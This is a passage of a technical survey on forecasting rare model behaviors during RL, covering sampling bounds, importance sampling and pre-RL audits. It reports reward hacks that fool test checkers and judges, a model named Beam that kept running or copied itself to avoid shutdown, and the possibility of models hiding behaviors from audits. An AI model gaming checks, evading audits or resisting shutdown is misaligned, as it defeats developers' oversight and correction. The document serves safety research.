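Under the growth equation, a rarer behavior's log-odds can rise faster from the start, because they rise in proportion to the behavior's rate times its reward gap. If one hack occurs in 1 percent of responses and earns 0.2 standard deviations more than the alternatives, while another occurs in 0.1 percent and earns 3 standard deviations more, the products are 0.002 and 0.003. The second hack's log-odds therefore rise 1.5 times as fast, although it is a tenth as common. Reporting only a combined starting rate of 1.1 percent would hide this difference.

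Of two hacks that earn the same reward, one can also spread further if reinforcing it on one problem makes it more likely on many others. The simulator measures this effect for each problem. The three problems with the strongest effect on hacking in other problems had all produced shortcuts such as stored answers, and they were not simply the ones with the most frequent failures. Such problems may matter more to a developer inspecting training data before RL than the problems on which the model hacks most.

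### Forecasts from rate and reward

The forecasts in the *Beam Model Technical Report* need much less data than SimHack does. Reflection AI applied the growth equation using a few dozen scored groups and one completed run. Under that equation, a behavior with almost no reward gap should stay near its starting rate, however common it is.

The correlation of 0.79 across 318 runs applies to gains in reward. Reflection AI gives no such figure for its forecasts of behavior and reports only that the forecasts got the direction of change right. Knowing the direction is useful, because it let the team change a reward that would have encouraged needless formatting. But getting the direction right is weaker evidence that the forecasts are accurate about timing, which a developer with a fixed budget of steps also needs to know.

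*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracks quirks that the open Tülu 3 models picked up during SFT, measuring them again after training on pairs of better and worse responses, and once more after RL. Some quirks grew and others shrank, and the researchers could not find a simple way to predict which. They were comparing checkpoints, however, and they suggest that the features favored in the preference data would help explain the changes. Reflection AI's conclusion seems to be the opposite, but the two reports are compatible because Reflection AI's equation would also fail without the reward gap. Both suggest that knowing a behavior is present after SFT does little to predict whether it will grow or shrink.

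Reflection AI's largest RL run used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks and generated more than 100 million rollouts, far more than were sampled for these forecasts. If its rate stayed constant, a behavior that occurs once in 10 million responses would appear about ten times in such a run, but it would almost certainly not appear in a few dozen groups sampled beforehand. The forecasts were also for separate, shorter runs that trained the model to be safe, accurate and helpful, so they do not test the method at the scale of the main run.

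New hacks appeared during that run. On software tasks, a judging model checked solutions that had passed their tests, and any it identified as hacks lost their credit for correctness. Reflection AI had to revise the judge's instructions as the model being trained found new ways to cheat, and it removed tasks on which it saw hacks succeed. These steps changed the reward during training, so even an accurate measurement of a hack's initial reward gap could have become outdated.

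A smaller case shows that a reward can be exploited in ways that are hard to foresee. To teach its model to admit ignorance, Reflection AI first used five reward levels, ranging from a confident wrong answer to a confident correct one. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit this. The team then switched to three levels, for correct answers, refusals to guess and wrong answers. Measuring how often the model used the exploitative wording before training would have been little help to anyone who did not yet know how the judge would score it.

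### What a forecast has to include

The two forecasting methods use different information:

| Information | Deng and colleagues | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 1,024 samples on every problem | a few dozen groups |
| Reward compared with other responses | recalculated for each simulated group | measured once before RL |
| Speed of learning | fitted on ten runs | fitted on one run |
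| Effect of one problem on others | fitted on the same ten runs | not in the equation |
| Order of problems | follows the planned recipe | not in the equation |

A developer would need to know which problems the coding model cheats on in its one in 10,000 attempts, because a cheat gets the largest advantage on problems that the model cannot solve honestly. The developer would also need to know whether the same cheat works on other problems, since the run_tests() trick spread easily, while EleutherAI's varied exploits did not.

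The reward gap may then change during the run. It shrinks if the model gets better at solving problems honestly, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's race between honesty and bluffing, and grows if training moves on to problems the model cannot solve. A forecast therefore needs the training plan, including the strength of the KL penalty, as well as measurements of the starting model. Golechha and colleagues found that Olmo 32B learned to hack faster when the penalty was weaker.

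Predicting a single onset step would also be misleading, because repeated runs of the same recipe reach onset at different steps. For a safety decision, the early end of the range is more useful than the median. Deng and colleagues also predict the step by which a fifth of runs will have reached onset, but their simulator predicts this only slightly better than five real runs do. Some runs do not follow a smooth curve. In several long runs, Golechha and colleagues saw the reward collapse to nearly zero, after which the model learned to hack again. One Olmo 32B run had learned to hack before its collapse and hacked more consistently afterward. They have no explanation for this, and an equation in which a rewarded behavior only grows would not predict it.

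Both methods also need examples of the hack. Without any, a developer can only estimate an upper bound on the starting rate, and cannot directly measure how much reward the hack would earn or how easily it would spread.

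## Estimating the rate of behaviors too rare to see

Thousands of samples with no hacks still give an upper bound on the rate of hacking. A tighter estimate requires extra assumptions or a way to make hacks appear more often.

### What zero hits rule out

The 95 percent upper bound is the rate p at which n independent samples would all lack the behavior only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

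Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and the earlier approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p turns this into

p ≈ 3/n.

With 10,000 samples and no hits, the bound is 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,300. The coding model that cheats once in 10,000 attempts would produce no hits in a sample of this size 37 percent of the time. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million takes 3 million samples without a hit. If there is one hit, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of samples.

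The bound applies only to the prompts and settings of the test. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 samples on each of ten prompts and never sees the behavior. The average rate over those prompts is then probably below 0.03 percent, but the rate on any one of them could be 0.3 percent, and the test gives no bound for any other prompt. One sample on each of 10,000 randomly chosen prompts would bound the average rate over the whole pool they came from, but not the rate on the worst prompt in it.

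Measuring a rate takes far more samples than bounding it. A standard error of 10 percent of the rate requires about 100 occurrences, which means about a million samples for a behavior that occurs once in 10,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rate of one in a billion would take about 100 billion samples.

### Errors by the grader

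Nobody can read millions of responses, so a program or another model usually decides which ones show the behavior. If this grader catches a share s of real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share it flags is

sp + f(1 − p).

When p is tiny, the second term dominates. Suppose the grader catches 90 percent of cheats and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest programs. In 10,000 samples from the cheating model, it would flag about 11 programs, about one of them a cheat. The estimated rate would be 11 times too high. A model that never cheats would get about ten flags, so the two models would be hard to tell apart. Subtracting the expected ten false flags doesn't help, because their number varies by about three from one test to the next.

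The 11 flagged programs are easy to check by hand, and doing so removes most false positives, but it doesn't find cheats that the grader missed. If the grader catches only half of all cheats, zero flags in n samples give a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n. If it misses one kind of cheat entirely, the test gives no bound for that kind.

Running the code is more reliable than asking a model to judge it, but it can still produce false positives. EleutherAI counts a program as a hack if it passes a flawed checker and fails a secure one. Ordinary bad code often met this definition for two exploit types: stored answers and programs slow enough to trigger an automatic pass. EleutherAI left both types out of its main analyses.

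### Prompts with very different rates

A behavior's average rate can depend on very few prompts. Suppose a model misbehaves 1 percent of the time on one of 1,000 prompts and once in a million attempts on each of the others. That one prompt accounts for 91 percent of the expected cases. A random sample of 100 prompts would omit it nine times in ten, and the estimated average rate would then be about a tenth of the true value.

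Prompts at the other extreme, where the behavior is very rare, determine how the results change with more attempts. On a single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, k. Averages over many prompts shrink much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why. They used earlier data on small Pythia models solving 128 mathematics problems and on larger models responding to 159 harmful requests. In most cases the average success rate followed

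−log(average success within k attempts) ≈ a k^(−b),

where a and b are constants. This is a power law. When success is nearly certain, the left side is close to the share of prompts still without a success. With b = 0.5, cutting that share tenfold takes 100 times as many attempts.

The power law comes from prompts with success rates near zero. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failing k times in a row is 1/(k + 1). After 99 attempts, 1 percent of prompts still have no success. These are prompts with rates near zero, since a prompt with a 50 percent success rate would almost never fail 99 times. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of prompts with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. Consistent with this, the curve for Llama 3 8B fell faster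 than a power law. The model gave a harmful response to every prompt within the sampling budget, so there was no group of prompts with rates near zero.

Prompts with no successes are therefore useful data. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the success rates of all the prompts, so that the number it places below the detection limit matches the number with no successes. On synthetic data, this method's error in estimating the exponent b was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the averages.

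### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

For a developer worried about misuse, the prompts most likely to produce harmful behavior matter most, and a small test will probably miss the worst of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how often the worst prompt in a much larger set will produce that behavior.

1. Collect a test set of queries from the same source as the future ones. For each query, measure the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that one response to it shows the behavior.
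2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share S of test queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, S is 0.001 for the highest score and 0.01 for the tenth highest.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. For a deployment with n queries, set S to 1/n, read the score off the line and convert it back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst query.

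The straight line in step 4 comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in random samples. For many distributions, the largest of many draws follows one of three standard forms, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces the straight line. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with the scaling laws of pretraining, so the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts work.

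For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the tenth-highest probability is 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) and the highest is 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks to two thirds of its size, from −6 to −4, when the query is ten times rarer. If the line continues, the worst of 10,000 queries has an exponent of −2.67, or a probability of 0.2 percent, and the worst of 100,000 has a probability of 1.7 percent. If the test had sampled each query once, it would probably have shown no harmful response.

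Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024 and two of their base models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics, another model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000. They also forecast the share of queries above a given probability, and the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each query once. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

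| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72 percent of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the error by 0.68. The method underestimated the worst query 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. Fewer underestimates are better for safety because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

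Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which researchers can compute without sampling, but other wordings would be just as harmful. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead sampled 100 to 500 responses to each query and counted those that contained a key term. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, though the probabilities were much higher than in the other tests.

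The method also worked for behavior that users had not asked for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 system prompts. When no prompt in the test set made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecast of the bad answer's highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the baseline. The advantage is small, and a model's multiple-choice answers may not predict what it does in an open-ended task.

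The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, which is false when users adapt their queries to the model's answers. The test set must also be large enough for its top ten queries to show the shape of the tail, and a few unusual queries can change the slope of the fitted line. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts up to about three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test set. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make such forecasts more reliable by training the agent so that its risk on a small set of tasks better predicts the worst case on a large one.

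### Making the behavior common and correcting for it

Step 1 of the forecast is expensive when every probability is tiny. Importance sampling can reduce the cost. The developer samples from a second model, called the proposal, which shows the behavior more often, and then weights each hit by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. With k samples, the estimate is

(1/k) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the responses x that show the behavior,

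where p(x) is the probability of the response under the original model and q(x) its probability under the proposal. Suppose the original model cheats once in 10,000 attempts, and the proposal produces the same cheats, in the same proportions, half the time. Each cheat then has a weight of 1/5,000. In 100 samples from the proposal, about 50 are cheats, and the estimate is 50/5,000/100, or 1 in 10,000.

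In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) build the proposal by shifting the original model's internal activations to make harmful responses more likely. A large shift produces more harmful responses but makes the proposal less like the original model, which makes the importance weights erratic. To limit this, they blend the proposal with the original model, or switch back to the original after the first part of a response. They use a subset of the queries to choose the settings that bring the proposal closest to the original model's own harmful responses.

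They first showed why a single response is a poor test. On 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent when it always chose the most likely token. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. These figures depend on a judging model, and 10,000 samples give it many chances to make a mistake.

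On five models, estimates from importance sampling with 1,000 samples mostly agreed with those from plain sampling with 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts in two models, and the reduction in samples was largest where the behavior was rarest.

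The method also made it practical to measure how much wording matters. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For one request, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, but plain sampling confirmed that they are real. With 100 samples per request, Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to 5 percent of the original requests and 31 percent of the worst rewordings.

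Angell and colleagues then used 30 percent of the rewordings to predict the highest rate among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. This was easier than forecasting for new users, because nearly every remaining request probably closely resembled one in the first group. They used the observed distribution of rates without fitting a tail to it, so their formula assigns zero probability to any rate above the highest one in the test, whereas the line that Jones and colleagues fit allows for higher rates.

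The lowest estimates are unconfirmed. The reference rates used to check the estimates come from 10,000 samples, so the smallest rate above zero is 1 in 10,000, and the comparison leaves out requests where no sample showed the behavior. One estimate for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which is far too low to check by plain sampling.

Grader mistakes can also distort the estimate more here than in plain sampling. Suppose the true rate is 1 in a million and the proposal shows the behavior half the time. A real hit then has a weight of about 0.000002, and a harmless response has a weight of about 2. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 samples, the estimate rises to 0.002, or 2,000 times the true rate.

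### Why importance sampling can miss most of a behavior

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average as long as the proposal can produce every response that counts, but a single estimate can still be far too low. Suppose a model cheats by editing the tests with probability 1 in a million and by storing the answers with probability 9 in a million. The proposal edits the tests half the time but stores the answers only once in 10 million attempts.

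In 1,000 samples, the developer sees about 500 cheats, all of them edited tests. Their weights are all similar, which looks reassuring, but the resulting estimate is 1 in a million and the true rate is ten times as high. About once in 10,000 repetitions, the sample includes a stored answer with a weight of 90, and the estimate jumps to 9 percent. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates on average, but a developer who runs the test once will almost certainly get the low number. Yang and colleagues stress that the developer cannot detect this problem from the weights in a sample, because the responses with the largest weights are missing from it.

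EleutherAI ran into this problem when estimating the rate of reward hacking. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on a set of exploits and saved checkpoints along the way. They used SFT instead of RL, so running many experiments took less compute. To estimate how often each checkpoint would use a different set of exploits, they trained a copy of the original model, called the donor, on solutions that used those exploits but included no reasoning. When the donor then reasoned before answering, its reasoning often included a plan to use an exploit. The researchers gave the first few words of this reasoning to the checkpoint, had it complete the response, and weighted each exploit by how likely the checkpoint was to produce those first words on its own.

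| Checkpoint | Importance sampling estimate | Rate from plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. The plain rate comes from only a couple of exploits in roughly 10,000 attempts, so it is uncertain, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. By checkpoint 76, the estimate was too high and exceeded 100 percent, which is possible because a few large weights can dominate the sum.

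The donor's reasoning was about exploiting the checker, but in most early exploits the model reasoned normally and still wrote code that exploited the flaw. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind 56 exploits at checkpoint 15 for words such as "cheat" and "bypass", and found none in 62.5 percent of them. At checkpoint 44, only 16.7 percent of exploits lacked such words. The proposal therefore covered deliberate hacks but missed the accidental ones, which were more common early on.

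The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. After the first few checkpoints, it ranked all six exploit types that would later exceed 10 percent above all ten that would not. However, this is a small sample, and eight of those ten came from models trained on unrelated data. Telling those models from the others is much easier than predicting which exploits will emerge in a single RL run.

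### Reaching rarer events

Importance sampling works better when the proposal covers more of the ways a behavior can occur. Yang and colleagues train the proposal by changing the model's weights to favor the behavior, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training needs only a signal that rises as the model gets closer to the behavior, not examples of the behavior itself. For an agent that deletes important data, the signal could be the probability of a delete command.

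They checked the method on events whose true rates they could calculate, such as a certain token appearing in a short text. They added up the probability the model gave the token at each step instead of waiting for it to appear. For events between one in 10 million and one in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. With 128 samples per estimate, 95 percent of estimates for GPT-2 Small were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead makes repeated small changes to a text, guided by a score. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, that approach produced no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. But a single token is much easier to define and aim for than a reward hack, and their largest model had only 2.6 billion parameters.

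Another method samples from the original model but puts more effort into promising responses. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause generation at intervals and group the partial responses by how likely they seem to lead to the event. They copy responses in small groups and drop some in large ones, adjusting the responses' weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is right on average however they form the groups.

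They compared methods on a small story-writing model that produced toxic text about once in 80,000 stories. With 14,336 samples per estimate, the best versions of their method were about twice as efficient as plain sampling, but the estimates still typically varied by more than the rate itself. A version that grouped stories only by their current toxicity was less efficient than plain sampling. The method of Angell and colleagues was also less efficient, with a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000, while plain sampling with the same budget would have one of about 2.9 in 100,000. The savings that Angell and colleagues found in their own tests may therefore not carry over to other models and behaviors.

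Liu and colleagues also tested a broader definition of the event by reusing the same samples with a lower toxicity threshold. The lower threshold raised the true rate from 4 to 29 in 100,000. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 3 percent off under the original definition and 58 percent too low under the broader one. Several versions of the new method stayed within about 2 percent. A developer who discovers a new kind of hack after a test would face the same problem if the samples came from a proposal built for the old kinds.

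### Searching without measuring

Some methods make rare behavior easier to find but don't estimate its rate. The most familiar is red teaming, in which people or models look for prompts that cause bad behavior. A success shows that a particular prompt can produce the behavior, but not how often ordinary prompts would. A failed search may only mean that the testers didn't try the right prompts.

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a search for the side effects of training. It compares a model before and after an update. At each token, both versions produce logits, which are the scores that the software converts to probabilities. Goodfire samples from

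amplified logits = after + α(after − before),

where α sets the strength. Each token's probability is then proportional to its probability after the update, multiplied by the factor by which the update changed it, raised to the power α. If an update doubles the probability of a rare token from 1 to 2 in 10,000, amplification with α = 5 raises it to about 64 in 10,000.

In one test, Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5 percent of it bad. The model then gave harmful answers to an unrelated question about once in 10,000 samples, and amplification raised this to 1 in 30. A model judged which answers were harmful, and one of the published examples only suggests trying to build a friendship with one's husband before leaving him. If the judge wrongly flags 1 in 20,000 harmless answers, those errors account for half of the unamplified rate.

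Another test followed OLMo 2 1B through RL with automatically checked rewards. Before RL, the model refused a request to say something hurtful in all 50,000 samples, so its compliance rate was probably below 1 in 17,000 under those settings. After RL, it complied once in 100 samples, at least a 160-fold increase. Five percent of the way through the run, ordinary sampling still found no cases of compliance in 50,000 samples, but amplification produced one in 25. At 30 percent, the rate under ordinary sampling was 1 in 300.

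Goodfire sampled at temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.95. These settings suppress unlikely tokens, so the rate before RL could have been higher at temperature 1. The search also requires a checkpoint from partway through the update or later, because it amplifies the difference between that checkpoint and the model before the update.

Amplified samples overstate how common a behavior is, and Goodfire recommends the method only for finding behaviors that other tests can then measure. The method also needs a suitable α, because too high a value makes the text incoherent. The OLMo test used 20 and the medical test used 0.3. Goodfire doesn't report how often amplification brings out a behavior that the finished model never shows, so an alarming sample early in a run is a reason to investigate, but it may not predict what the finished model will do.

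## What an audit before RL can establish

A pre-RL audit samples the starting model to look for behavior that training might amplify. If a developer checks 10,000 sampled coding solutions for cheating and finds none, the cheating rate is probably below 0.03 percent, by the 3/n bound. But Reflection AI generated more than 100 million rollouts in its largest run. A model with a cheating rate below 0.03 percent could still cheat up to 30,000 times in 100 million rollouts on similar prompts.

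### How many clean samples a run would require

To expect at most one cheat during the run, the developer would have to show that the rate is below 1 in 100 million. That takes 300 million samples without a cheat, or three for every rollout in the run, and the same ratio applies to runs of any size. In Reflection AI's run, the machines that generated rollouts made up about 80 percent of the computing resources, so sampling three times as many responses of the same length would take about 2.4 times as much computing as the whole run. A grader that wrongly flags one honest program in 1,000 would produce 300,000 false alarms among these samples.

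Even if the expected number of cheats in a training run is only one, there is a 63 percent chance that the run samples at least one. Showing that this chance is at most 5 percent takes about 58 audit samples without a cheat for every training rollout. Plain sampling therefore cannot show that a behavior will be absent from a run using less compute than the run itself. EleutherAI hoped that importance sampling could, by showing that a hack's rate is orders of magnitude too low for the run to produce it. But its early estimates were up to 100,000 times too low, and an estimate for one class of hacks does not bound the rates of other classes.

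A weaker bound might be enough, because a behavior still has to grow after it first appears. At its measured starting rate, the word "Tuesday" would have appeared about 20 times in Prime Intellect's run, and the run_tests() hack about 46 times in the 200-step run on LeetCode problems. Both became common. Ruling out 20 occurrences in 100 million rollouts would take 15 million samples without the behavior, at about 12 percent of the cost of the run. However, fewer than 20 occurrences might be enough for a behavior to become common. The number needed depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the reward gap, so a developer cannot choose a safe threshold by sampling the starting model.

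### What a hit establishes

A confirmed cheat is much more informative than a clean result. One hit in 10,000 samples puts the rate above about 1 in 195,000 with 95 percent confidence. Even at that rate, the cheat would appear about 500 times in 100 million rollouts on similar prompts, so training would almost certainly sample it. The developer can also run the cheat through the training checker to see whether it earns the reward, try it on other problems, repair the checker, and write a detector to use during the run.

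Finding the cheat in an audit does not establish that it will spread. If the checker rejects it, training will make it rarer. If it earns the same reward as an honest solution on problems the model usually solves, it will spread slowly or not at all.

### Differences between the audit and the run

The audit bounds the behavior's rate only on prompts similar to the ones it uses, and RL environments are hard to imitate. Reflection AI's tool-use tasks offered the model 62 tools on average, and those with several user messages averaged about 13 turns and 30 tool calls. An audit made up of short questions would not cover such tasks, and realistic tests take enough resources that developers run few of them. To test its finished model, Beam, for dangerous autonomy, Reflection AI ran 20 simulated tasks in each of 16 scenarios. If a scenario produces no violations in 20 attempts, the upper bound on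 its violation rate is still about 14 percent at 95 percent confidence.

What an audit finds can depend heavily on which scenarios it includes. In three scenarios, Beam had a chance to keep running or copy itself without permission, and its overall violation rate was 30 percent. Every violation came from one scenario, in which a shutdown would have stopped the model before it finished its job, so an audit without that scenario would have found no violations. If a similar number of attempts counted in each scenario, Beam's violation rate in that one was around 90 percent.

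Several other models scored zero on the same scenario because they never noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. A weak starting model may likewise pass a pre-RL audit because it lacks the skill to see an opportunity to misbehave, and RL on long tasks is meant to improve such skills.

Rates also change during training, even for behavior that RL targets directly. When Reflection AI trained a specialist model for safety and helpfulness, the model's rate of handling harmful requests correctly rose by 8.3 percent relative to the SFT checkpoint, and its compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5 percent. Merging it with another specialist later reversed about half of the rise and most of the fall. These behaviors were common, and the developers measured them throughout. A behavior that begins near zero can change far more. For example, a model trained on small graphs learned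 to solve the large ones it had always failed.

Different motives can also produce the same behavior. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes a negotiation in which collaboration, flattery and subtle coercion all close the same deal. If each earns the same reward, counting successful deals would not show which one the model relies on.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) describes how a coding model's reasoning about a hack changed during training. The model learned to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every test comparing it with the right answer passed. At step 40, the model's reasoning treated this trick as a correct solution. By step 140, it acknowledged that the trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. On a fixed set of hacks, the share that the model defended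 as correct fell from 82 percent at step 40 to 14 percent at step 200, while the share that it recognized as wrong rose from 11 to 74 percent. An audit that recorded only the code would have missed this change in reasoning.

A capable model might withhold a behavior during an audit. If it did, no number of samples without the behavior would put an upper limit on how often the behavior could appear later.

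### How much the starting model decides

The case for early audits begins with the claim, which Reflection AI attributes to industry reports, that most of a model's safety-relevant behaviors are already present after SFT. Reflection AI's own experience partly supported this. The SFT checkpoint was informative, but the frequency of a behavior could change dramatically during RL. A behavior can also be present but too rare for an audit to find reliably. If it occurs in 1 in a million samples, an audit of 10,000 samples has a 1 percent chance of finding it.

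Deng and colleagues found that onset varied widely among runs that began from the same model, which is the main evidence against relying on the starting model. An audit measures only that model, but the training recipe also includes the problems and their order, the learning rate and the number of rollouts.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* also argues that the RL stage carries the greatest risk. According to the paper, models behave fairly well after instruction tuning, but RL then gives them their last large jump in capability, favors whatever reasoning gets results, and can make their character drift.

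Geodesic Research, the group behind the toy models described earlier, agrees about the danger but concludes that developers should prepare the starting model for it. The group argues that misalignment learned during long RL runs may be difficult to remove, so preventing it is better. It wants starting models that are less likely to try misaligned ways of thinking, which would lower the starting rate, and that learn them less readily when trained on them, which would slow their growth after training has sampled them. It also wants to stop such thinking from carrying over to deployment or making a model broadly misaligned.

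These positions are compatible, because a better starting model can help even if it does not determine the outcome. How much it helps is still an open question. Geodesic Research says the field has not yet seriously tested this. It is now running such tests by preparing large open-weight models and then training them with realistic RL on agentic tasks.

### Changing the starting model through pretraining

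The best evidence that developers can change a starting model's dispositions comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One version had ordinary data, and another had most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two had ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one version's documents and badly in the other's.

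The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between one aligned and one misaligned action. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about the situations in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles, but none for the 1,503 drawn from textbooks.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
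| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook results show that the aligned documents had effects beyond the situations they described. Adding them only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, and the method lowered average performance on seven capability benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points.

Much of the difference survived post-training. Tice and colleagues gave every version the same SFT, then trained it on pairs of better and worse responses. With a system prompt asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time on the article questions, against 34 percent for the ordinary version. But the version with misaligned documents, which had scored worst before post-training, now scored better than the ordinary one, so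 an audit of the base models would have ranked those two in the wrong order.

None of this training was RL on the model's own samples, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit would survive RL. Geodesic Research reports that others who repeated the method have seen alignment get worse during RL. The scores also measure choices between two written options, not how often the model starts out taking an action in a coding environment. Even if 9 percent were the starting rate for such an action, it would be high enough for RL to amplify. In Prime Intellect's stories, the word "forgotten" went from 7.8 percent to half of all responses in 11 steps.

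### Why lowering a rate may only delay amplification

Training data that makes a hack rarer does not change the reward the hack earns. Suppose a hack with a starting rate of 1 in 10,000 would become common at step 100 of a 10,000-step run, and better pretraining or SFT cuts its starting rate to 1 in a million. Under the law for raw advantages, the hack would take 100 times as long to become common, which is the full length of the run. Under the square-root law, it would become common at about step 1,000, and if the log-odds rise at a constant rate, at about step 150. Depending on the algorithm, the same hundredfold reduction could therefore delay the hack by nearly the whole run or by only about 50 steps.

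A delay can amount to prevention if the run ends before the hack becomes common, if training never samples the hack, or if the model gets so good at honest work that the hack no longer earns more reward. But a developer who later extends the run, or starts another from the final checkpoint, may undo this protection by giving the hack more time to become common.

Lowering the rate also makes the audit less useful. A cheat with a rate of 1 percent would appear about 100 times in 10,000 samples, and the developer could use those samples to find and repair the flaw in the checker. If SFT first reduces the rate to 1 in 100,000, the flaw remains, but the same audit has a 90 percent chance of finding no examples of the cheat.

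Shaping the starting model may achieve more when two motives earn the same reward. In the toy models, the motive that started out more common came to dominate, so making the other one more common before RL would permanently change the outcome. This supports Geodesic Research's approach, but it also suggests a weakness in audits, because the starting share matters most for equally rewarded motives, which are the hardest to measure by counting behavior.

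### Ranking behaviors by rate and reward

A developer can get more from an audit by combining each behavior's rate with its likely reward. In the growth equation that Reflection AI uses, the log-odds of a rare behavior initially rise in proportion to its rate times its reward gap. If a developer can think of a cheat that the model's samples don't contain, they can estimate its reward gap by writing an example by hand and running it through the checker. They can then use the audit's upper bound as the cheat's rate. The table ranks four invented behaviors after an audit of 10,000 samples, with the reward gap in standard deviations.

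| Behavior | Hits | Rate | Reward gap | Rate × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the test file | 1 | up to 0.047% | 3 | up to 0.0014 |
| Needless formatting | 500 | 5% | 0.02 | 0.0010 |
| Replacing the checker | 0 | up to 0.03% | 3 | up to 0.0009 |
| Unusual variable names | 2,000 | 20% | 0 | 0 |

The model never replaced the checker in the samples, but if the true rate of this behavior were at its upper bound, it would begin to grow almost as fast as a behavior found in one of every 20 responses. Ranking by hits alone would have put it last. The true rate may be far below the bound, so a high rank is a reason to repair the checker or collect more samples, not a prediction that the behavior will grow.

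Another advantage of examining the reward directly is that the result does not depend on the starting model. Reflection AI did this for its tool-use tasks. Where it had a correct solution, it confirmed that the solution earned the full reward and that doing nothing earned zero. It also required that the model could not guess the expected answer from the prompt. Fixing a flaw found this way removes the reward for the hack, however rare or common the hack is. But developers can test only for flaws they think of, and Deng and colleagues note that closing every loophole in advance gets harder as environments become more complex.

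### Small pilot runs

In a pilot run, the developer runs RL briefly with the real environments and reward and watches which behaviors become more common. This tests the parts of the training recipe that an audit leaves out. Reflection AI used trial RL runs to check its professional-work tasks before adding them to the main run, and revised or removed those that caused problems.

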